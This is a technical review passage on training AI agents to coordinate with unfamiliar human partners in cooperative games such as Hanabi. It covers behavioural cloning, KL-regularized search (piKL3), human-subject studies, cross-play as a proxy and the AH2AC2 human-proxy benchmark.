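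The first experiment put ten agents on a grid, where they earned points for reaching goals and lost points for colliding. Twenty self-play runs produced two incompatible conventions, in effect driving on the left and driving on the right. A newcomer trained with self-play and 20 examples, two from each agent in the group, learned the convention of the nine agents it joined. Imitating the examples without self-play did not produce a good driver.

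In the second, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. That allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different codes, but three examples, one per landmark, are enough to identify the group's code, so imitation was enough for the speaker. Imitation alone failed badly for the listener, which also had to learn to move to the landmark, while self-play with a fairly small number of examples did well.

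In the third game, two players could collect plants for 1 point each or step on a stag together for 5 points each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, because hunting earns no points unless the partner hunts too. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents to hunt by changing the rewards, then gave a new agent examples of those agents playing the original game. With a moderate number of examples, the new agent often learned to hunt, and it scored higher than agents that had trained together without any.

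All the partners in these experiments were trained agents that had converged, unlike people who play Hanabi online. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 240,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena, with an average score of 15.88 in the training set. They doubt that observationally augmented self-play can represent partners of such varied skill, because the data come from many players whose strategies do not form a single equilibrium.

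### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning trains a network, called a clone, to predict each move in a recorded game from everything the player had seen by then. The method does not assume that people play an equilibrium. Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours during training, as for Clone Bot, and their clone gave its highest probability to the person's move in 63.63 per cent of cases in games it had not trained on.

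How well two clones play together depends on how they use these probabilities. If each always makes its most probable move, they average 19.72 points. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which used the same kind of data, reports that they average 8.81 if they draw moves at random according to the probabilities. That is about 7 points below the average of the games the clone learned from.

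Rare mistakes explain much of this. If a clone has a 3 per cent chance of misplaying a card on each turn, a pair of clones will make at least three misplays in a 65-turn game, and so lose all its points, about 31 per cent of the time. Jacob and colleagues found that their clones made many mistakes because they sometimes sampled improbable moves and because the recorded games contain bad moves.

A clone that always chooses the most probable move avoids many individual slips, which is how it can outscore the average player it imitates. But clones still fall short of strong players. Jacob and colleagues note that in chess, a clone trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 appears to play clearly below that level in all but the fastest games, where people have little time to plan. Clones of weaker players can outplay the people they imitate, so the shortfall grows with the strength of the players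 imitated. This is probably because strong players look ahead, and a network that predicts their moves without looking ahead reproduces only part of that skill.

### Best response to a clone

A clone can also serve as a training partner. Because its policy stays fixed, an agent can treat its moves as part of the game and use ordinary reinforcement learning to learn to score as well as possible with it. If the clone modeled people perfectly, no agent could score higher with them than this best response.

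Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents to play with a clone of human players in a simplified Overcooked, in which two players put onions in pots and deliver soup. For each of five kitchens, they split 12 to 17 recorded games between people into two halves and trained one clone on each. The first clone was the training partner, and the second stood in for a person in tests. When paired with the second clone, self-play agents struggled to score even as well as the first clone did. The agents trained with the first clone did much better than the self-play agents.

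Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paired each with one kind of agent. In three kitchens, the best response scored higher than two kinds of agent trained without human data. In the other two, it scored about as well as the better of them. Its advantage over all kitchens was statistically significant, but smaller than when the agents were paired with the clone. The researchers suspect people learned the other agents' habits during the game, which a clone can't do. One self-play agent used only the top pot and waited while its human partner filled the bottom one.

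Carroll and colleagues considered whether clones make good training partners simply because their erratic play exposes the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, because agents trained with a varied population still did badly with people, but they did not rule it out.

The method is weak in positions that people never reached, because the clone has no examples to learn from. Its moves there are accidents of training, and reinforcement learning will exploit those that raise the score. Suppose people who play Cat and Dog always remove the wall, so their clone has no examples of a player leaving the wall standing and using the light. If the clone happens to guess "cat" when the light is on and "dog" when it is off, the best response is to use the light and score 10 instead of 5. The agent has again learned a private code, this time with the clone, and the same policy averages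 0 with a person who guesses blindly.

Hu and colleagues warn that such strategies can confuse people, who may play differently than usual or even quit because their partner seems to make no sense. Their own best response averaged 23.19 with the clone, 3.5 points more than two clones score together, which they consider suspiciously high for such a weak partner. But a good partner should raise a weak player's score, so the average alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from exploiting the clone's quirks.

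### Searching near a human policy

Jacob and colleagues proposed a way to improve on a clone without drifting far from human habits. Their program looks ahead, and it pays a penalty for choosing moves that people rarely choose. The clone supplies the anchor policy, from which the program measures its departure as a KL divergence:

D(π, anchor) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / anchor(a) )

This is 0 if the two policies are the same, and it grows as π shifts probability towards moves that are rare under the anchor. On each turn the program maximizes

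Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(π, anchor)

where Q(a) is the estimated score after action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/anchor(a)) must be the same for every action. This gives the sampling rule:

P(a) ∝ anchor(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, this rule is the same as the one for a player with an entropy bonus, with λ in place of α. Forkel and colleagues' high-entropy agents stay near random play, while Jacob and colleagues' stay near human play.

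Suppose a team has one life left, and a player can give a hint, discard, or play a card it knows nothing about. The anchor probabilities and estimated final scores below are invented for illustration.

| Action | Anchor | Q | P at λ = 10 | P at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a hint | 0.50 | 18.0 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Discard | 0.40 | 18.5 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Play the unknown card | 0.10 | 8.0 | 0.04 | below 0.00001 |

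At λ = 10 the player mostly does what people do, but plays the unknown card less than half as often. At λ = 1 it almost never plays that card, and it prefers to discard because discarding is worth half a point more than the other safe move. Discarding becomes the more likely of the two safe moves when λ falls below about 2.2. In general, the player favors a rarer human move over a more common one only if the rarer move's advantage in points exceeds λ times the logarithm of the ratio of their anchor probabilities.

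The same formula shows how the anchor discourages private codes. If people make the usual move half the time in some position and give a particular signal once in a thousand turns, the signal must be worth 6.2 points more than the usual move at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it must be worth 62 points more, which is impossible because the maximum score is 25.

For less extreme moves the protection is weaker. The penalty can't exceed what the player gains by leaving the anchor, which in Hanabi is at most 25 points, so at λ = 10 the divergence is at most 2.5. A player who always made a move that people make 9 per cent of the time would stay within that limit. Jacob and colleagues prove a similar limit, inversely proportional to λ, for simultaneous-move games. Data are therefore needed to judge how human the resulting play looks in practice.

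In Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues estimated Q with SPARTA. The player considers hands it might be holding, tries each legal action with each hand, and simulates the rest of the game with both players following the clone. SPARTA normally rules out every hand for which the partner's policy would have made a different move. This fails with people because a person may make a move the clone would never make, which rules out every hand. Jacob and colleagues therefore used a learned belief model, as in off-belief learning, but trained it on games between clones.

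The table gives the share of human moves that the method predicted and the average score when both players used it. A λ of 0 means search without a penalty.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Score, moves drawn at random | Score, most probable move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.30% | 20.23 | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.04% | 23.11 | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.22% | 22.60 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.44% | 21.63 | 22.93 |
| Clone alone | 63.63% | 8.81 | 19.72 |

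At λ = 10, the method predicted human moves about as well as the clone. It scored 15.23 when it sampled its moves and 21.98 when it always chose the most probable one. Most of the improvement came from avoiding moves that might lose all the team's points, since these have a much lower Q than their alternatives. The players otherwise kept the clone's ways of signalling.

Search without a penalty scored lower than search with λ = 0.5 because each player assumed the other followed the clone, when the other was also searching. The penalty kept both players close to the clone, so this assumption was nearly right.

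### The three steps of piKL3

Hu and colleagues applied the penalty at three stages and called the combination piKL3. The first stage, piKL-IL, produces a better model of people for the agent to train with. They generated 250,000 games between players that used the sampling rule with the clone as anchor. Each player drew its own λ for each game from one of four bell-shaped distributions, centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10. Players with a high λ play much like an average person on Board Game Arena, while those with a low λ are stronger but still play in a human-like way. With 10,000 simulated continuations per move, generating the games took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors.

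Hu and colleagues then trained a new network to imitate these games, giving it the centre of each player's λ distribution as an extra input so that one network could imitate several levels of skill on request. The procedure can be repeated, using each new network to play out the simulated games for the next round, but one round was enough in Hanabi. The original clone remains the anchor in every round, which stops the model from drifting from human conventions.

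The second stage, piKL-BR, trains a best response to this model by Q-learning, which updates an estimate of the score that each action leads to. The usual update moves the estimate for the current action towards the immediate reward plus the value of the next action, and assumes that the next action will be the one with the highest estimate. Hu and colleagues changed how the agent picks that next action:

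Q(τ, a) ← r + γ Q(τ′, a′), where a′ is the action with the highest Q(τ′, a′) + λ log anchor(a′ | τ′)

Here τ is what the agent has seen, τ′ is what it has seen by its next turn, r is the reward in between, γ is a discount factor, and the anchor is the clone. The penalty affects only which action the agent chooses, so Q still estimates the score in points.

Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 at this stage, mainly to settle near-ties in favour of what people do. If people make one move half the time and another 5 per cent of the time, the agent chooses the rarer move only if it is worth at least 0.23 points more. This stops the agent from exploiting small quirks in its partner, but exploiting large ones can still raise its score. In Cat and Dog, suppose the clone assigns a probability of 0.99 to removing the wall and 0.001 to turning on the light. The penalty for using the light is then 0.69 points,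 much less than the 5 points gained from the accidental code. Preventing this would take a λ above about 0.72.

In the third stage, the agent searches during play, because people will lead it into positions it never met in training. The sampling rule now uses piKL-BR as the anchor, with λ set to 2, and the search simulates the partner with the model from the first stage. A move that scores 10 points less than its alternatives loses more than 99 per cent of its weight relative to them, while a move that scores 0.2 points less loses about 10 per cent. The search therefore corrects blunders and otherwise leaves the trained policy almost unchanged.

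Scores rise at each of the first two stages. Each column shows the first-stage model playing at the skill level set by that λ, and each average is over 5,000 games.

| | λ = 10 | λ = 5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| piKL-IL with its own copy | 21.81 | 22.06 | 22.66 |
| piKL-IL with piKL-BR | 22.99 | 23.10 | 23.34 |

The original clone scored 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself, about 2 points below even the weakest setting. These scores show that the model got stronger and that the best response plays well with it. They don't measure play with people, which Hu and colleagues tested separately.

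### One game with a stranger

For the first experiment with people, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, Twitter, Facebook advertisements, the Board Game Arena forum and two Discord channels. Testers who finished received a $40 or $80 gift card. Each played one game with piKL3, one with the plain best response to the clone, and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts came from a well-known Discord group, had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours, and were paid for the time they spent waiting and playing.

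Hu and colleagues hid players' identities by giving everyone a random username, turning off the chat, and making the agents wait longer before difficult moves. They scored games strictly, and the testers rated their own skill. The averages below include standard errors.

| Testers | With human experts | With plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
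| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperforms human experts as a partner for strangers. Its lead is 2.64 points, but the standard error of that difference would be about 1.95 if the two averages were independent, so the result is suggestive at best. The results don't distinguish piKL3 from the plain best response. piKL3's lead over it totals 25 points across all 56 games, and the two newcomers account for 20 of those points.

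Human experts averaged 23.14 with testers who called themselves experts, without any chance to agree on conventions first. Surprisingly, they averaged only about 11.7 with the 42 non-expert testers, while piKL3 averaged about 16.5 with the same testers and the plain best response about 16.7. The standard error of the experts' scores with beginners implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, which fits a mixture of games that scored around 20 and games that ended on the third misplay.

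These scores bear on how much Hanabi players need to agree on beforehand. Strangers from the expert community did very well together, probably because they had read the same guides. Hu and colleagues give the same explanation, and add that many advanced players prefer other variants and mostly play with people they know. Strangers from different communities often did badly, even when one was very good. The agents had learned from Board Game Arena, where the players are more varied and include fewer experts, so their training data matched the typical tester better than an expert's habits did.

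### Repeated games with experts

Because piKL3 trains with stronger models of people, Hu and colleagues expected its advantage to show mainly with strong partners. In the second experiment, expert players played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned 60 cents per point.

| | Plain best response | piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 |
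| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% ± 4.0 | 31.9% ± 4.4 |

The p-values were 0.097 for the average and 0.058 for perfect games. Hu and colleagues call the results strongly suggestive but acknowledge that their statistical significance is limited. Both p-values match a one-sided test that treats every game as independent. A two-sided test would give about 0.19 and 0.11, and games by the same expert are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

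One point matters more here than at a lower score. Hu and colleagues note that an agent trained from scratch takes about as long to improve from 20 to 21 points as to reach 20. Experienced players also value perfect games highly.

The experiment doesn't show which of the three stages helped. Hu and colleagues lacked the money and time to test each one separately, or to include other agents, such as those trained with off-belief learning or k-level reasoning. Those agents score around 16 with a clone, while piKL3 and the plain best response score around 23, and Hu and colleagues thought a comparison would be unfair to methods that use no human data. Nobody in these experiments played with an agent trained without human games, so the results don't show how much human data help an agent play with people.

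Experts scored 21.21 with the plain best response, a fairly good result for an agent that trained only with a clone and could have exploited the clone's quirks. Either it exploited them only mildly in Hanabi, or the experts learned to work around this over repeated games. Self-described experts scored 16.93 with the same agent in a single game, more than 4 points lower, which fits the second explanation. But the two groups knew different things about their partner and may have differed in other ways.

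### How much human data the method needs

Hu and colleagues say the main limitation of piKL3 is that it needs large amounts of data. In the traffic experiment, 20 examples were enough because self-play taught the agent to drive and the examples only had to select one of two conventions. piKL3 needs far more because the clone trained on recorded games has to respond sensibly in almost any position, since every later step uses it as a partner, an anchor or both.

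A best response to a clone loses its advantage when the clone is trained on much less data. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) released 1,858 two-player games for developing agents. A best response to a clone of those games scored 19.41 with the paper's human proxies, while off-belief learning, which used no human games, scored 21.04. The released games may also be a poor guide to how people play after a misunderstanding, because they contain few such positions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* reports that games were selected only if they scored at least 13 and had no third misplay.

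Some tasks outside Hanabi seem to need much less human data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that anchoring self-play to a small amount of recorded human driving improved coordination with human proxies. In that experiment, as in the traffic game, agents can learn most of the skill from simulation and need the human data mainly to learn the habits that other drivers expect. Skill and shared habits are harder to separate in Hanabi, because knowing when a card is safe to play depends on knowing what a partner's hint means.

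The recorded games also have to come from players like the agent's intended partners. A clone of Board Game Arena's players learns their average, so if H-Group players read a hint one way and casual players another, the clone gives some probability to each reading. This keeps the agent from relying too heavily on either reading, but also from fully using a convention with a partner who knows it. Hu and colleagues suggest an anchor that adapts to each person over repeated games. Such an agent would have to learn a new partner's convention from that partner's moves, and it would have very little evidence in the first game.

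## Does agreement among trained agents predict success with people?

Researchers who want agents that play well with people usually compare methods by cross-play or by scores with a human proxy, because games with people are slow and expensive to arrange. Hu and colleagues, who proposed Other-Play, call cross-play "a cheap proxy" for a method's potential with people. They reason that if separate runs of one method can't play together, its agents are unlikely to play well with agents from another method, let alone with people.

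A good cross-play score directly shows only that agents from different random seeds agree. Agents might still disagree if two teams wrote their own code from the same description, and they might all disagree with people. Suppose every run of one method learns to drive on the left, while the runs of another split evenly between left and right. The first method has perfect cross-play and the second has poor cross-play, but in a country that drives on the right, all of the first method's cars would be dangerous and half of the second's would do well. Cross-play measures how consistently a method arrives at one convention, which may not be the one people use.

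The evidence for agreement between seeds is strong, but the evidence for agreement between implementations comes from a single study of a different game. Experiments with people support using cross-play to rule out bad methods, but not to rank good ones.

### Separate implementations

The high cross-play scores of Other-Play, off-belief learning and high-entropy training in Hanabi each come from one team's code. Designers who agreed only on the general method would each write their own program and decide many details its description leaves open.

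Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, simulated such designers. They made 22 versions of Other-Play on top of independent PPO and trained eight agents with each, 176 in all. The versions differed in network type, entropy coefficient, learning-rate schedule, starting weights, discount factor and other details that affect PPO's performance. The agents played Yokai, the cooperative game in which a high entropy coefficient alone had not worked. Wolski and colleagues discarded the eleven versions that scored too low in self-play. This seems fair, since a real designer would also notice a weak score before pairing an agent with unfamiliar partners.

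Agents from the other eleven versions averaged 4.89 with agents from their own version and 4.85 with agents from other versions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure runs from 4.61 to 5.17, so the experiment could have missed a gap of a few tenths of a point, but not a large one. Wolski and colleagues let each agent play only one partner from its own version, because a few bad runs can distort a full cross-play matrix. In one version, three of the eight agents were much weaker than the others. At least one of the three appears in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, so they would have dominated the average.

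Wolski and colleagues conclude that cross-play between seeds is a reasonable substitute for cross-play between implementations, but they tested only one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method. One team also made all the versions, presumably with the same understanding of Other-Play and of Yokai's symmetries, whereas two teams working from a published description could differ on both. The comparison also can't detect a detail that makes a version's agents poor partners for everyone, because that lowers both averages. Forkel and colleagues found such a detail in Hanabi, where changing how much the agents relied on estimated future scores cut cross-play by eight points.

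### Twenty players from a board game club

Hu and colleagues tested their Other-Play agent with the same 20 board game club members who averaged 9.15 with a self-play agent. The members knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with each agent and received no information about either. To reduce the effect of lucky deals, two members played each deck, one with each agent. Hu and colleagues also alternated which agent came first.

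The members averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of their games, against 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. Excluding the ties, a result at least this favourable to Other-Play would occur by chance about 0.4 per cent of the time if the two agents were equally good.

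Cross-play predicted which agent would do better with people, but was a poor guide to how much better. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed, and agents trained like the Other-Play agent averaged 22.07 with one another. (The second group also varied in network design, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.) The gap was about one point with other agents and 6.6 points with people. Even with partial scoring, the Other-Play agent scored about six points lower with people than with other agents, and the self-play agent scored almost twelve points lower.

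### Similar scores, different preferences

Other researchers had already written programs by hand that scored about 15 with people, so it was unclear whether a learned agent was a better partner than a carefully written one. Siu, Peña and colleagues compared the two kinds in one experiment in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), using Other-Play with the auxiliary task as the learned agent and SmartBot as the rule-based agent. They expected people to score higher with the learned agent and to prefer it, because Other-Play training is designed for unfamiliar partners.

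Twenty-nine adults each played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. About half played with each agent first. After every game they rated twelve statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", from 1 to 7. At the end they compared the two agents directly.

The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of one point. If single games varied as much as in Hu and colleagues' test, where the standard deviation was about 5.5 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 with 87 games per agent. Scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, which Siu and colleagues attribute to people learning.

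Participants' preferences were much clearer. They favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight final questions, including which agent they trusted more, which they understood better and which was the better player. Opinion was split only on which agent required more mental effort. Some participants found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up trying to cooperate with it. After the agent failed to act on several hints, one of them said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

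Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent. Over three games, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with it, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three nevertheless gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the Other-Play agent lower on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding than the ten less experienced participants did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts play by recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents. They also point out that Hanabi players commonly agree on conventions before a game and review it afterwards, whereas Other-Play assumes a partner who has trained to play with strangers for the first time.

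The paper also reports that more experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot but not with Other-Play. This is weak support, because the correlations between experience and score, 0.25 and 0.19, are nearly the same.

### What people's ratings follow

The 2021 experiment compared only two agents, so it couldn't show which features of an agent people respond to. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 participants. Each participant played four games with one randomly chosen agent and four with another, and the first game in each set was practice. Six of their ratings made up a teamwork score for each agent.

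Before testing the agents with people, Siu and colleagues had them play one another. One of the learned agents, Any-Play, was trained with an extra reward for varied play. Ross Allen helped develop Any-Play and also worked on this study. The table shows each agent's average score with a copy of itself, with separately trained agents of the same method, and with a mixed pool of Hanabi agents.

| Agent | Self-play | Same method | Mixed pool |
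|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.90 | 23.00 | 16.40 |
| Any-Play | 23.13 | 22.00 | 16.13 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 21.27 | 21.17 | 12.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.43 | 23.30 | 14.82 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.17 | 23.93 | 13.54 |
| SmartBot | 23.29 | – | 10.39 |
| HolmesBot (rule-based) | 20.68 | – | 6.20 |
| Random moves | 1.18 | – | 1.64 |

People gave the off-belief agents some of the highest teamwork scores. They rated Other-Play and Any-Play low, although those two had done best with the mixed pool. Excluding the random agent, the correlation between an agent's average score with the pool and its teamwork score was only 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The correlation with the teamwork score was 0.17 for self-play scores, 0.23 for cross-play scores within the same method, and 0.20 for the points people scored with the agent.

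Siu and colleagues emphasise that an agent's average score with other agents can predict people's ratings better than the human team's score does. The correlations are 0.23 and 0.20, a difference too small to support much, and the first covers only the learned agents. A correlation of 0.23 also accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings. Each agent has one cross-play score, however many people rated it, so the correlation depends on five distinct values, three of which belong to off-belief learning. The data therefore can't show whether people liked the off-belief learning agents for their high cross-play or for some other feature, such as their reliance on literal hints. The study also did not measure how well cross-play predicts the points that people score.

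Obvious mistakes seem to have hurt the agents. Participants could press a button when a partner's move looked questionable. In 43 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after an agent played a card, the agent could have known that the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding a card known to be playable one percentage point more often is associated with a teamwork score 9 points lower on a 35-point scale. In the agent-only games, no agent except the random one did this more than about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the data.

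The larger study also didn't reproduce the clear preference for SmartBot. Participants rated it about the same as Other-Play. The 2025 paper describes this as consistent with the earlier result, but it is closer to the ratings from the less experienced participants in 2021. The 2025 participants came mostly from a general pool of research volunteers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and many may have been new to the game.

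*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) extended a smaller 2024 pilot study to 94 students. Each student played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, and two with a Rainbow agent that had learned by playing with Piers. The students did not learn whether a partner was human until after the games. They then filled in two questionnaires, one on how cooperative the partner seemed and one on how much the pair felt like a team.

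Attig and colleagues expected the human partner to get the highest ratings and the Rainbow agent the lowest, because its moves would be the hardest to interpret. They used the comparison to check their two questionnaires, and report that both distinguished better partners from worse ones. But the Rainbow agent's ratings are weak evidence about cross-play, since it had trained with a single fixed partner. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, found that most agents trained this way play well only with partners they have met in training, although training with one rule-based partner produced a much more general policy.

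### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

These studies are hard to compare because each used different participants, agents and measures. Dizdarević and colleagues created the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) so that researchers could test their agents with the same human proxies.

They built the proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, all by players who used H-Group conventions. First they trained a clone on these games. They then continued training a copy of it in self-play with independent PPO, and added a penalty for moving away from the clone. The copy minimizes

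(1 − λ) × PPO loss + λ × Σ clone(a) ln( clone(a) / proxy(a) )

where the sum runs over the possible moves. They set λ to 0.2 or 0.3 for the two-player proxies and to 0.1 or 0.15 for the three-player ones, and made two proxies for each number of players.

The proxies' penalty is also a KL divergence, but it takes the two policies in the opposite order from the one Jacob and colleagues used. If the clone makes one move 99 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, and the new policy makes each half of the time, the divergence is 0.64 in the proxies' order and 1.61 in Jacob and colleagues' order. The proxies' penalty is therefore heavy for giving up moves that people often make, and lighter for adopting moves that people seldom make.

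Self-play training removed most of the clones' fatal mistakes. The two-player clones had lost 11 and 18 per cent of their games, while the proxies lost 0.1 per cent or less and averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points. With three players, the clones lost between 66 and 76 per cent of their games and the proxies less than 0.4 per cent.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways that the proxies still played like people. In unseen games, the two-player proxies gave the highest probability to the move the human made 63 per cent of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less often than their clones. They gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information about the cards they played. When the researchers repeated the training from a clone without the penalty, the resulting agent played badly with the proxies.

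All these checks use recorded games, and the scores in them are unusually high. The two-player set averages 23.09 points, while *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on the same site. The lowest score in the set is 1, and a lost game would count as 0, so the set apparently contains no lost games. The proxies therefore represent skilled players who share a written system, in games that mostly went well. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation would be to have people play with the proxies, and leave this to future work.

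Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on a server so that researchers can't train on them. A team has to register its evaluation in advance to receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games, and the results appear on a public leaderboard. The team may train on 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games from the larger set. An optional second task is to predict people's moves in games that remain private.

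### Scores on the first leaderboard

Most of the baselines are familiar methods. The regularized clone uses the same procedure as the proxies, but only with the public games.

Fictitious co-play, which earlier researchers had tested in Overcooked, trains an agent with varied partners. It starts by training a population of self-play agents separately and saving copies of each at several stages. A new agent then trains with all the copies, so it meets different conventions and levels of skill. AH2AC2 used 36 agents saved at four stages, or 144 partners.

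The table gives mean and median scores with the proxies. The prediction error measures how poorly a method predicts people's moves, so lower is better. DeepSeek-R1, a language model without Hanabi training, played only 100 games in each setting.

| Method | Two players: mean | Median | Prediction error | Three players: mean | Median | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | – | – | – |
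| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 12 | 29.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 11.55 | 6 | 5.97 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 12.87 | 18 | 6.40 |
| Regularized clone | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Independent PPO in self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 0 | 8.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 0 | – | 14.62 | 18 | – |
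| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | – | 14.38 | 18 | – |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Human proxies, trained on all games | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 | 20.86 | 21 | 0.62 |
| Best response to a clone of all games | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 | 18.80 | 19 | 7.53 |

The best response to a clone scored lower than off-belief learning, which uses no human data, when only the public games were available to learn from, but 1.55 points higher when all the games were.

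Training with varied partners helped only a little. Fictitious co-play scored about four points more than plain self-play in two-player games and about the same as Other-Play. Each partner in its population had learned its own private code, and 36 codes are a small sample when a single colour code has 120 relabelled versions. Nothing in those partners' training favoured H-Group's conventions.

The clone of the public games predicted people's moves better than any other baseline, yet it had the lowest score in both settings. The best-response agent predicted moves very badly but had the second-highest score with two players. An agent can evidently play well with people without making the moves they would make. The clone's median score was 0, so it lost at least half of its games, a weakness it shares with the larger clones.

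Other-Play's two-player games had a median score of 19 but a mean of 13.91. If the games it didn't lose averaged about 20 points, it lost roughly 30 per cent of all its games. Agents with a few serious misunderstandings can therefore play well most of the time and still have a poor average.

The comparison also doesn't separate the quality of each method from the effort put into it. Dizdarević and colleagues used the original trained network for off-belief learning but trained a new and fairly simple network for Other-Play, so its score is weak evidence about the agent that Hu and colleagues tested with people. They also trained fictitious co-play only once, because its population of agents required so much computation, and plain self-play only once, because they included it only to illustrate a known failure.

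### Where cross-play and human-like partners disagree

The earlier tests with Clone Bot used agents that were easier to compare, since the Other-Play and off-belief agents had the same network design. Other-Play scored about one point higher than the first level of off-belief learning in cross-play, but five points lower when paired with the human-like Clone Bot.

Cross-play is more informative when it is very low. SAD agents, for example, did very badly with one another and with Clone Bot. An individual agent from an inconsistent method could still happen to match people's habits, but a designer can't identify it without evidence from people or proxies for them. Hu and colleagues call high cross-play a necessary condition for playing well with people at a first meeting, which is a sensible rule for a designer without that evidence. High-entropy agents score slightly higher in cross-play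 than off-belief agents, but that doesn't show they will suit people better.

Human proxies are a closer substitute for people, but each represents a particular group. Level 4 of off-belief learning scored about four points more with the H-Group proxies than with Clone Bot, which learned from the varied players of Board Game Arena. Part of the difference comes from skill, since a stronger partner makes fewer fatal mistakes. The ranking of partners can also reverse between groups of people. In the piKL3 experiments, self-described experts scored higher with human experts than with either agent, while beginners scored higher with either agent.

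## What compatibility costs in score and in new strategies

An agent that unfamiliar partners can understand may have to give up strategies that work only with copies of itself. In Hanabi, how much score it loses by doing so depends on the number of players. All figures below are averages under strict scoring.

| Players | Best self-play score known in 2022 | Self-play, low entropy | Cross-play, high entropy |
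|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.62 | 24.51 | 24.46 |
| 3 | 24.83 | 24.76 | 24.55 |
| 4 | 24.96 | 24.59 | 24.30 |
| 5 | 24.94 | 24.09 | 23.59 |

The first column comes from *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (Grooten, Wemmenhove and colleagues, 2022), which collected it from earlier work. The other two columns come from Forkel and colleagues. Their best cross-play agents used the network that processes public and private information separately.

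With two players, separately trained agents score 0.05 points less than the low-entropy agents do with their own copies, and 0.16 less than the record. With five players, the gaps are 0.50 and 1.35. These gaps are large for scores this close to the maximum of 25. The record five-player team averages only 0.06 points below it, while the separately trained agents average 1.41 below. No strategy can average 25, because some shuffles can't be won, such as one with all fifteen 1s at the bottom of the deck.

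Agents that learn from human games score lower. In two-player games, the search that Jacob and colleagues anchored to a human clone scored 23.72 when paired with a copy of itself, about 0.8 points below the low-entropy agents. The H-Group proxies averaged 22.76 with two players and 20.86 with three, but their designers wanted them to imitate people, not to get the highest score. Part of the gap also comes from the starting point, since Jacob and colleagues' search began from a clone that scored 19.72 and improved on it by 4 points.

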